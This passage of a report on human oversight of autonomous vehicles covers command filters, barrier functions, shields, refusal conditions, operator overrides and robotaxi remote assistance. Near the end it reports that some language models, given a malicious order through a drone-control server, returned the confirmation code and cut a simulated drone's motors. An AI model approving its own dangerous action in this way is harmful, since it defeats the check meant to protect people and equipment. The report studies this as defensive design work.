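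Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, ran two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students, and again found no improvement in rejecting wrong advice. When they pooled six experiments that used this task, they found that fuller displays helped people accept correct advice more often, decide faster and work with a lower workload, but did not help them reject wrong advice more often. Fuller displays also made people more inclined to agree with the program.

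The results may conflict because the two groups of experiments required people to catch different kinds of error. In the 2016 study, the students had been sent the fact that made Plan A wrong, and the agent's reasons helped them notice that the fact conflicted with the plan. The Australian students had to find an error in the program's arithmetic. Reliability may matter too, because the 2016 agent was wrong more often than the Australian program. In an earlier experiment by the Australian group, fuller displays helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable program, but not from a more reliable one.

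If the first explanation is right, read-backs should work best for mistakes about intent, because the operator already knows what they intended. The survey boat's operator can quickly tell that "depths for the tanker" is the wrong goal, but would struggle to spot an error in the boat's tide calculation.

Experts may be able to catch the second kind of error as well. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers watched two software agents manage simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. They noticed that one agent was treating a faster aircraft as a threat to the one ahead, although the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". The sessions were meant to improve a design, so they provide no error rates to compare with the students'.

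### When the operator has the wrong mode in mind

A correct read-back of a command can still mislead an operator who is mistaken about the vehicle's mode, because the same command may have different effects in different modes. Suppose weed has wrapped around the survey boat's propeller. The operator presses "stop", and a technician on the dock reaches over the stern to clear the weed. The boat acknowledges "stop" in both manual and waypoint mode, but the command cuts the motor only in manual mode. In waypoint mode, it pauses the route and the boat holds its position, so the propeller starts turning again once the tide has moved the boat a few metres.

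*Mode confusion* of this kind contributed to the accident at Channel Islands Harbor. Engineers then made the drone boats' mode more visible, but the towboat's captain could not have learned about the 80-metre rule from the word "autonomous" on a hull. A label describing the consequence, such as "stop and hold position: propeller live", would be safer than the name of a mode.

Even an accurate display of the current mode may not reveal a danger during a handover. In the Altair trial, a fuel switch in the wrong position stopped the engine. The aircraft was flying normally before the transfer, so the crews needed to compare the two stations' settings beforehand rather than have a better display of the aircraft's state.

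There is plenty of guidance on displays, but practice has lagged behind it. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, requires feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Under Joseph Lyons's model, operators should also know in advance whether a robot may override their directions. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles and concluded that existing displays did not meet operators' needs even before the planned shift to supervising several vehicles at once. None of these works measured how many mode errors a better display prevents.

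### Guards and second steps

Designers can also make a dangerous command harder to send. A guarded control has a cover or a separate physical button, and a two-step control requires the operator to arm a function before using it. Both protect against slips, such as touching the wrong part of a screen. Support for them comes mainly from engineering judgment and accidents, since the experiments on plan displays tested neither kind of control.

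The accidents also show the limits of confirmation steps. The Global Hawk's termination system already had a separate arming tone, but it gave no protection when Nellis transmitted a valid sequence. In Baltimore, the operators switched off collision avoidance deliberately and would presumably have answered "yes" if asked whether they were sure. Someone who has clicked on the wrong buoy will also confirm it, unless the prompt shows something that looks wrong, such as a chart with the route leading out of the harbour.

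*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* reports a small trial with robot arms in which participants stated what they wanted, reviewed an ordered list of actions and then approved it with a single "Go". All 14 of their requests went through this review. Participants took an average of 198 seconds to reach execution, compared with about 300 seconds for planning by hand, and reported a low workload. The trial didn't test a version without the review, so it can't show how many mistakes the review prevented.

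### Habit, misplaced trust and lost time

Operators who approve one correct read-back after another may stop reading them. Suppose that, without a confirmation prompt, a slip would start the survey boat's engine once in 1,000 launches. A prompt that stops nine slips out of ten reduces this to once in 10,000. If operators press "yes" out of habit and the prompt stops only one slip in ten, the engine starts by mistake nine times in 10,000 launches, compared with ten without a prompt. In a 2026 vessel-docking experiment, *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation*, two researchers acting as operators accepted 14 of 16 recommendations as issued, after an average of 4.83 seconds. These figures are as consistent with careful checking of good advice as with habit.

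Letting operators decide when they need more information has worked poorly. When the Australian students could choose, they opened the fuller display on only 41 per cent of missions, and their decisions were no better than with a fixed display. They did not open it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Reserving prompts for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as turning on the autonomous mode, is more promising. The prompt could also require a specific action, such as selecting the buoy again on a blank chart, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing "yes".

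A second objection is that explanations make people trust wrong plans. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can deepen over-reliance, especially when they are demanding to read or merely make advice sound plausible. Average scores can hide this. Suppose a display only makes people agree 5 percentage points more often, whether the advice is good or bad. If the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, people gain 4 points by accepting more good advice and lose 1 by accepting more bad advice, so their score for correct decisions rises by 3 points. The display still does harm overall if accepting a bad plan is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which could easily be the case when a plan might sink a boat.

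The pooled Australian results are better than that, because people accepted more good advice and still rejected at least as much bad advice. But in at least one earlier experiment, people with a fuller display rejected bad advice less often and were worse at telling it from good advice. Designers therefore need to test read-backs with wrong plans and count how many of them operators catch, instead of asking operators whether they trust the vehicle. Read-backs might also work better if they stated what the plan leaves out, such as "This route ignores the ferry timetable", because that gives the operator something to check. Describing the vehicle as "highly confident" discourages checking.

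Confirmation also takes time. The Australian students needed about 11 seconds to judge a plan correctly, which would have used up two-thirds of the 16 seconds available in Baltimore. Barnes and colleagues accept that human agreement is impractical in some fast-changing situations and would let a vehicle avoid a collision without permission. They also describe a missile defence system that the operator can override until a critical moment, after which it acts automatically. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026) reports that emergency services in Denmark and Spain similarly want drones to have high autonomy for routine work, with quick ways to intervene when risk or uncertainty grows.

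Much of the confirmation can also happen before launch, when a short delay matters little. An operator who has approved "go round moored craft at 10 metres" does not have to approve the manoeuvre for each barge, but that approval did not take account of a barge with divers working beneath it.

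## Checking a command before and during execution

The operator who approved that rule did not know about the divers, but the boat may detect their warning flag when it arrives. It can respond only if its software treats the command as a request to be tested. This approach lies between literal execution and free choice. The software compares the command with current conditions, then carries it out, changes it or declines it, and keeps checking while the vehicle moves. The operator still chooses what to do, and the software can only restrict that choice. A *command filter* is the component that compares a command with safety limits and passes, alters or rejects it.

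### One metre at a time

In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to small drones that take directions by speech, gesture or on-screen button. In their model, developed mainly at the University of Notre Dame, the operator first pairs with one drone. The drone turns to face the operator and follows directions from the operator's point of view, so "go right" moves the drone to its own left. Each request then goes through six stages.

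| Stage | What happens to "go right" |
|---|---|
| Interpret | The software matches the words to a move and estimates its confidence in the match |
| Validate | It predicts the path and checks it against the terrain, other drones and the drone's flight limits |
| Constrain | If the path is unsafe, it shortens the move until it is safe, or rejects it |
| Execute | The drone makes the approved move |
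| Monitor | The software repeats the safety checks during the move |
| Complete or abort | The drone finishes the move, or breaks off and hovers |

A horizontal move covers at most 1 metre and a vertical one at most half a metre. The drone must also stay within a sphere around its starting point, with a radius of 5 metres in Nelson and colleagues' example. The software re-centres this sphere whenever a new command arrives, so ten requests to go forward can take the drone 10 metres. The sphere therefore limits drift and overshoot on a single request, but not the total distance an operator can send the drone over several requests.

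The drone may move only if its software is confident enough about the request, its own position and its terrain map, and if its information about nearby drones is recent enough. Nelson and colleagues write these thresholds as symbols, without numerical values. As with the two red buoys, the right threshold for a request depends on how much more harm a wrong move would do than a needless refusal.

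Shortening a move can also defeat its purpose. An operator may say "go back" to get the drone away from a child. If a wall limits the move to 20 centimetres, the operator gains little and needs to know at once that the drone has not gone the full metre.

Nelson and colleagues have tested the model only in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. The drone stopped or shortened its moves when they put obstacles in its way. The tests did not include wind, errors in satellite positioning or delays on the radio link, and the gesture recognition worked at close range in ideal conditions.

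### The sender and the sense of a command

These stages assume that the request came from the operator, so the vehicle needs authentication to check that it did. The sender usually attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the vehicle rejects any message whose code doesn't match. If the code also covers the vehicle's identity and a time stamp or counter, the vehicle can reject a command meant for another craft or a recording of an old one. The Global Hawk that crashed in 1999 had no such protection on its termination receiver.

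Authentication does not catch a wrong value from an authenticated sender, such as the taxi speed of 155 knots. A plausibility check, which compares the command with the vehicle's state, might catch it. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that combines both kinds of check and through which language models command drones. The design treats the model as an untrusted commander. The server authenticates each command and checks that the sender may give it. It then checks that altitude and speed are within limits, that the destination is in a permitted zone, and that the drone's state meets the command's preconditions. If the checking software itself fails, the server blocks the command.

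In 110 simulated trials, models received an order to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, and no aircraft left the permitted zone. With that many trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 3 per cent. The checks added little delay, taking a median of 0.12 milliseconds, compared with at least 200 milliseconds for a typical exchange between model and server. Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 tests that imitate a hostile or confused commander, and the server handled all of them as specified. But designers tend to test a check against the attacks they thought of when designing it.

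The checks themselves can contain mistakes. Drones measure altitude from sea level, from the take-off point or downwards from a reference point. Ramos Silva and Burke found that five times in their own code, mixing these had turned "20 metres above home" into an order to fly underground. In one case, the autopilot had reset its zero altitude to the point where it last armed its motors.

A command can also be safe now but ruin the mission later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. For the survey boat, such a check would flag a detour around the barge that leaves too little battery for the last three lines, though not a survey of the wrong channel. Ramos Silva and Burke likewise acknowledge that a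 server can refuse a command it recognises as unsafe but cannot guarantee what the commander intended.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Rejecting a command outright is often more than safety requires. If a boat is approaching another vessel slightly too fast, its software can reduce the speed and leave the rest of the command alone. *Control barrier functions* make this idea precise. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, set out the standard form, which for a single control is:

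minimise (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

u₀ is the operator's command, and u is the command the vehicle executes. The barrier function h measures the safety margin, which is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The condition limits the rate at which the margin can shrink to a constant γ times the margin that remains. Of the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from u₀.

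For example, a rule might require a boat to stay at least 80 metres from a stationary vessel, with γ set to 0.1 per second. The margin is h = d − 80, where d is the distance between them in metres, and the closing speed may not exceed 0.1 × (d − 80) metres per second. The operator commands a closing speed of 3 metres per second.

| Distance | Highest closing speed allowed | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|
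| 120 m | 4 m/s | Closes at 3 m/s, as commanded |
| 100 m | 2 m/s | Closes at 2 m/s |
| 90 m | 1 m/s | Closes at 1 m/s |
| 80 m | 0 m/s | Stops closing |

The filter first intervenes at 110 metres. If the operator keeps commanding 3 metres a second, the boat is 91 metres away ten seconds later and 81.5 metres away after thirty. It keeps slowing as it approaches the 80-metre limit and never crosses it.

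A larger γ makes the filter interfere less but later. At 1 per second, the filter leaves the command alone until the boat is 83 metres away. The boat must then slow down at 3 metres per second squared, which is hard braking even for a car. At 0.1 per second, it needs only a tenth of that deceleration. This is why *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) argues that designers must prove that an acceptable command always exists within the vehicle's true limits. If they just assume it, the guarantee holds only while such a command exists.

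The other vessel may also move, so a cautious filter accounts for its worst possible movement. If it could approach at 1 metre a second, the boat at 100 metres may approach at only 1 metre a second, because the rule allows a combined closing speed of 2 metres a second at that distance.

The smallest change to a command may not be the one that least disrupts the mission. A boat can often avoid an obstacle either by slowing down or by turning, and the filter needs weights to compare a change in thrust with a change in rudder. Depending on those weights, the survey boat either stops short of the barge or steers around it. Both are equally safe, but only steering around the barge gets the chart to the tanker's pilot on time.

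### The same rule on a towline

If the same filter is on while the boat is being towed 10 metres behind another vessel, the margin is 10 − 80 = −70 metres. The condition then requires the distance to grow by at least 0.1 × 70 = 7 metres a second, or almost 14 knots, even if the operator has commanded the boat to do nothing.

For a free boat this is a reasonable way to recover from being too close. It would move off quickly, slow down as the gap widened, and be 54 metres away after ten seconds. On a towline the gap cannot widen, so the requirement never drops and the boat keeps pulling at full effort against the vessel it is supposed to protect. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the boat can change its distance from the other vessel. The example illustrates how a safety rule can cause harm when its assumptions fail. It does not reconstruct the software of the boat that capsized its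 towboat in 2025, or any other real controller.

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*. They report that if boats start too close together, there may be no command that satisfies the filter. Their software then relaxes the condition just enough to make a command possible, with a heavy penalty that favours aggressive action to restore the distance. This helps boats that have drifted together in open water, but a boat under tow needs a different safeguard, such as a check that it is free to move before the rule takes effect.

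### Results on the water

Paine and colleagues tested their filter by having boats cross a 64-metre circle from different sides at the same time. They simulated 100,000 encounters for each of three methods: software that follows the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, the barrier filter, and both together. A near miss means two boats came within 10 metres of each other, and a collision means they came within 3 metres.

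| Method | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rules only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

The filter's own limit was 15 metres, so the 174 near misses mean that it broke this limit at least 174 times when working alone. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the filter's simple model of a boat, which leaves out wind, currents and slow turning. Even so, the filter eliminated collisions in the simulation, and combining it with the collision rules gave the best results on nearly every measure. The collision rules led boats to slow down and let an encounter resolve itself, whereas the filter alone sent them on long detours.

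The team then tested three different unmanned boats alongside a small crewed boat, whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the collision rules. The four boats crossed paths repeatedly for an hour without a collision. In one round with only the filter running, the largest unmanned boat made several sharp turns before getting clear. An hour of crossings cannot confirm a collision rate measured in 100,000 encounters, but it shows that the same filter can work on boats that handle very differently.

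Trende and Ögren tested a vehicle that is harder to control, a hydrofoil boat that travels at about 5 metres a second and has a minimum turning radius of 10 metres. They assume a constant speed, so their filter can only steer. The filter treats everything beyond a straight line as the obstacle, and reduces the margin by the distance the boat needs to turn parallel to that line. That distance is 10 metres for a boat heading straight at a fixed obstacle. The filter also tries 12 angles for the line and picks the one that changes the steering least.

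Letting the filter choose the angle of the line reduced the average delay from 10.3 seconds with a fixed angle to 6.8 seconds, in 500 simulated runs per method. In sea trials past one stationary obstacle and one moving at 1 metre a second, the detour was also smaller when the filter could choose the angle. The real boat kept further away than the simulated one, probably because its steering did not respond quite as the model predicted. This error increased the clearance, but a different error could have reduced it. The filter does not yet apply the collision rules, so the boat may pass another vessel safely but on the wrong side.

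### A simple controller in reserve

Another approach leaves the command unchanged until the vehicle is close to danger, then switches to a simpler controller. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, called *Simplex*, to 2001 work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that is safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous. It now appeals to designers who want to use machine learning, because they have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

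The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent a collision. If the survey boat approaches the barge at 3 metres per second and the backup can slow it at 0.3 metres per second squared, the boat needs 15 metres to stop. One second of delay adds 3 metres and the required clearance adds 10, so the monitor must switch at 28 metres. If engineers can prove only half that deceleration, the calculated stopping distance doubles and the monitor must switch at 43 metres. The boat then loses its better controller 15 metres earlier, even though it may still be able to stop in the original 15 metres.

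In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) say the main drawback of Simplex is that it can allow only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the backup. Barrier filters, by contrast, can chatter, or switch rapidly between commands. Jäger and colleagues propose several backups, with the vehicle's software working out which are safe in the present conditions. Stopping, for example, is a good backup beside a barge but a poor one in a ferry lane.

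The backup also has to fail differently from the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that simple duplication is vulnerable to faults that both copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. The Fire Scout's altimeter, which read two feet when the aircraft was at 500 feet, would have misled any backup that relied on it.

Between a complete switch and a small correction lies blending. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a blended filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot aboard. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. The smallest margin during the predicted turn determines a number λ between 0 and 1, and the aircraft receives

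(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control.

Over five flights in September 2024, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and the edge of a permitted area, separately and in combination. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and dive out of that band. The g-force did exceed its limits by fractions of a g, because the filter limited the commanded g-force, which the aircraft briefly overshot. The researchers also mention earlier tests in which the method stopped a small drone travelling at over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed a boundary.

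Near the altitude limits, the F-16 bounced gently up and down as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions. Giving the pilot less control there would have smoothed this out, but Singletary and colleagues decided that pilots should keep some. The pilot was aboard, so the tests did not include the delay of a remote link, which could make the bouncing worse.

### Shields that limit their own interference

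Barrier filters suit quantities that change smoothly, such as distance and speed. Many mission rules instead concern sequences of events, such as leaving a dangerous area soon after entering it. A *shield* enforces these rules, which engineers can write in temporal logic. Before the mission, software identifies the situations from which the vehicle can still keep every rule, whatever happens next. During the mission, the shield passes commands that lead to one of these situations and replaces all others.

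*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a surveillance drone that receives one waypoint at a time. An operator gives the orders and a planner turns them into waypoints. Operator fatigue, a planner fault, or corruption on the radio link might cause a bad waypoint, and the shield works without identifying the cause. One of its rules is that the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps, written as G (zone → F[0,2] ¬zone).

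The operator orders the drone to watch location 12, inside the zone, and stay there. The shield lets it fly in, then overrides the command to stay and sends it to location 15. The planner continues as if the drone were still at 12. When the operator next chooses location 13, the planner sends that waypoint, but there is no direct route from 15 to 13, so the shield sends the drone towards 14. If the operator then orders it back to 12, the shield has to divert it again.

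An earlier type of shield is guaranteed to depart from the planner's commands for at most a fixed number *k* of steps in a row after a mistake, so operators know when their commands will take effect again. Nobody can build such a shield for this mission, whatever the value of *k*, because an unlucky series of orders could keep the drone deviating from the planner's commands forever.

Humphrey and colleagues therefore propose an *admissible* shield. It uses the shortest guaranteed limit where one exists and, where none exists, picks the deviation that could end soonest if the operator and planner help. For example, if the drone is at 14 while the planner has it at 13, and the operator orders it to wait at 13, the drone can catch up. Relying on such help is reasonable because operators are not trying to defeat the shield, but they lose the guarantee of when they will regain control. Telling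 the planner the drone's actual position would address the problem more directly, if the planner can use that information.

Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe how safety functions can also interfere with each other. One function in a driverless car braked hard when the car strayed from its path near an obstacle, and another limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. When the car made a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made it stray from its path. The car then braked, the lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of a junction. Each function worked as intended, so testing them one at a time would not have found the fault.

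### Reasons to decline

Sometimes no altered version of a command is acceptable, and the vehicle should refuse. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz set out five conditions for accepting an instruction in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015). A robot may decline if any of them fails. Applied to the survey boat, they look like this:

| Condition | When the survey boat might decline |
|---|---|
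| It knows how to do the task | Someone orders a water sample and it has no procedure for taking one |
| It is able to do it | The battery cannot cover the route |
| It can do it now, given its other goals | The new task would delay the tanker's chart |
| The speaker's role gives it a duty to obey | The order comes from a passing yacht |
| The action breaks no norm | The route crosses the ferry lane |

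An operator who knows why a command was rejected can decide whether to charge the battery, change the priorities or choose another route, instead of guessing. Ramos Silva and Burke's server likewise returns the rule that blocked a command and suggests how to fix it.

In one of Briggs and Scheutz's demonstrations, a person told a small robot on a table to walk forward. The robot refused because it detected the edge, but walked when the person promised to catch it. The exchange shows that a refusal can prompt a person to supply missing information, but the robot could not check the promise. If an unmanned aircraft accepted "the runway is clear" in the same way, its safety would depend on the person being right.

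A vehicle may also have to abandon a valid command because the vehicle itself develops a fault. On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental unmanned jet, landed twice on the US aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*. On its third approach, according to the Navy, the jet detected an anomaly in a navigation computer and diverted to Wallops Island in Virginia, where it landed safely. Checking the order to land would not have revealed the problem, because the order was authentic, clear and suitable for an aircraft in working condition.

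The Navy had assigned Wallops Island as the diversion field beforehand, so when the aircraft refused one command, it followed another that people had prepared for such a case. Refusing a command is safe only if what the vehicle does instead is safe. Without a reachable airfield or enough fuel, the same refusal might have lost the aircraft, and a rougher landing on the ship could have been the better choice.

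### Who may override the filter

Operators and designers disagree about whether an operator should be able to override a filter that blocks a command. Undated notes on unmanned combat aircraft, published by the Federation of American Scientists, give the filter priority. The aircraft they describe would not descend below a set altitude "even if commanded", to guard against orders given in the heat of the moment. It would also ignore commands that might make it stall.

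Makers of crewed airliners have long disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override the software's limits. In normal operation, Airbus's electronically controlled airliners will not bank or pitch beyond set limits, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 resists, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limit. The argument for letting people override software is that it can be wrong about the danger. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The pilots could disconnect the motor the software used, but neither crew regained control.

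Operators may want to switch off even a good filter, partly because they experience its needless delays every day but hardly ever notice the accidents it prevents. If one command in 1,000 is unsafe, a filter that blocks 99 per cent of unsafe commands and 1 per cent of safe ones will block 99 unsafe commands and 999 safe ones out of every 100,000. About nine in ten of its blocks are therefore mistakes. But if each unsafe command would have caused an accident 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, the filter prevents as much harm as 99,000 delays would cause, while causing only 999.

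Overrides cause the most harm when they remove more protection than the task requires, as when the VICAR 602's operators disabled its collision avoidance entirely. A safer design would let the operator suspend one rule, for one object, for a few minutes, while the vehicle shows that the rule is off. Some overrides are hard to avoid because rules can conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues cite Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked car and forbid them to cross a double white line. If a car is badly parked on a narrow road, a vehicle that must obey both rules has to wait behind it until someone decides which rule it may break.

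A safety check can fail if the person or program that gave the command can also approve an exception. Ramos Silva and Burke's server asks the commander to confirm dangerous actions, such as cutting the motors, by returning a code that it sends with a warning. In a test with a malicious order, some language models returned the code and cut the motors of a simulated drone. They could not make it climb to 5,000 metres, because confirmation could not override the altitude limit. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that a dangerous command should require a second step through a separate channel, which they have not yet built.

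Unlike other commands, those to land or return home need no confirmation in this system, so that nothing delays a recovery. A person with a radio controller can also take over the drone without going through the server, but only while the controller is in hand and within range.

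## Asking the operator, and acting when the link is lost

A driverless taxi has nobody nearby with a controller, so when it gets stuck, it can send a question to a person in a distant control room. In this arrangement, called *remote assistance*, the person answers the question or suggests a path, but the car still controls its own steering and brakes.

### How a stuck car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains how the company's robotaxis get help. In its example, a car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and the car's software cannot tell which lane they close.

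The car sends a request, and software assigns it to a free agent whose training covers that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras beside a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent may confirm which lane is closed and let the car decide what to do. For harder problems, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.

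Other companies divide the work differently. In early 2026, seven of them answered questions from US senator Edward Markey. Motional wrote in its letter that its car stops and sends the agent a plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that would take the car outside its pre-approved behaviour.

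All seven companies wrote that the car can reject an agent's answer. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's software also keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

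Nobody outside the companies can check how much the cars depend on this help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often agents intervene. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This drop shows that its cars improved at one task, but not whether they now request help less often overall.

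### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers the car by watching its camera feed, so any delay on the link affects the steering. According to research cited by Markey's office, remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 0.3 seconds. A car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about 4 metres in that time. Remote assistance tolerates delay better because the car handles braking and collision avoidance itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 0.15 seconds to its US centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad.

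The boundary between the two is less clear than the companies suggest. Tesla says in its letter that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and driving at no more than 16 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 3 kilometres an hour, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

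The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo's assistants are in a real sense human drivers, though not full teleoperators. The label matters for licensing and liability. How the car responds to a particular answer matters more for its behaviour, because an assistant can cause a stationary car to move without touching a steering wheel.

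### Fourteen operators and a set of buttons

Designers also have to choose which suggestions an operator can make. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, built a tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left", "Reroute" and "Progress Slowly", and tested it with 14 people. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. The participants worked through three scenarios: police blocking a road, a merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle such as a fallen tree.

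All but one participant considered guiding a car with such commands realistic and desirable. Their doubts mostly concerned the busy junction. Four were reluctant to use the U-turn command there, because turning round would not get the car into the traffic it had to join. One objected to "Reroute" because a car might meet heavy traffic anywhere. Participants also wanted to know how a new route would change the arrival time.

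Five participants wanted the "Progress Slowly" command refined. One of them could not tell whether the car would creep forward until told to stop or stop by itself after a fixed distance. Another participant distrusted drawing a route on the map because it creates "something static in a dynamic world", and a motorcycle could be on the line by the time the car follows it. Four participants would have preferred a steering wheel and pedals at the junction, where they might need to change their minds immediately.

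The study is better evidence of what confuses operators than of which commands are safe. Participants clicked through 175 prepared screens instead of directing a moving car, and could not judge the speed of other traffic, which they would need to do at a busy junction. They rated the interface's usability about equal to the average from 21 earlier studies, but its information quality somewhat below average. Tener and Lanir also leave open whether commands save time, since the operator may have to watch until the car has carried them out.

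### A school bus in Austin

An operator can also give the wrong answer to an easy question. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped.

An automated car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied, and nobody crashed.

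The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo's agents hold Philippine licences. The stop arms were out throughout the exchange, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second should still have shown them. The agent may have misread the video or the question, or been influenced by the drivers who went past.

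Wrong answers don't explain all the violations. The Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct their software. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case in Austin on 25 March. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), federal regulators began examining in November whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

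In the January case, the only one in which investigators have described a remote agent's answer, the car acted correctly until it queried the agent.

### Should the car overrule the answer?

The companies say a car will refuse unsafe advice, but this violation still happened. The car may have been checking for the risk of a collision. Such a check would not have stopped it, because the lane past the bus was clear.

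Tener and Lanir propose that a remote operator should be able to override a "logical" constraint, such as a solid line that keeps the car from passing an animal, but not a physical obstacle, such as a wall. This rule would let the operator override a school bus's stop arm on the far side of the road, because the arm is a legal signal and not an obstacle, even though it protects children who may be about to step out.

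A better approach is to treat the answer as evidence. Suppose the car's software gives a 90 per cent probability that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent.

If the software had started at 50 per cent, the same answer would have reduced the probability to 2 per cent. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only if the probability is below about 1 per cent, so in both cases it should wait and ask someone else. A second "No" from an agent whose mistakes are independent of the first agent's would reduce the figures to 0.4 and 0.04 per cent, and the car could go. But two agents who look at the same blurred video may well make the same mistake, so the second answer would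 then add much less.

The opposite error is to let the car overrule every answer that conflicts with its own perception. A car that has mistaken steam from a drain for a wall needs a person to correct it, and if it always trusts its own perception, it will wait until the steam clears. The right balance depends on which mistake is worse. A car can accept "stop" from an agent on weak evidence, because an unnecessary stop in a quiet street does little harm, but it should accept "go" only on evidence that outweighs what it has detected itself. On a motorway, where stopping is dangerous too, the car should treat the two answers more equally.

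### When a question is worth the wait

The earlier example of the two red buoys gave asking a fixed cost. Once a vehicle is under way, the cost depends on how long the answer takes. A vehicle should ask if

L₀ − L₁ > c × w

L₀ is the expected loss from the best action the vehicle could take without an answer from the operator, and L₁ is the expected loss once it has an answer. The value of the answer is L₀ − L₁. Each minute of waiting adds a loss of c, and the expected wait is w minutes.

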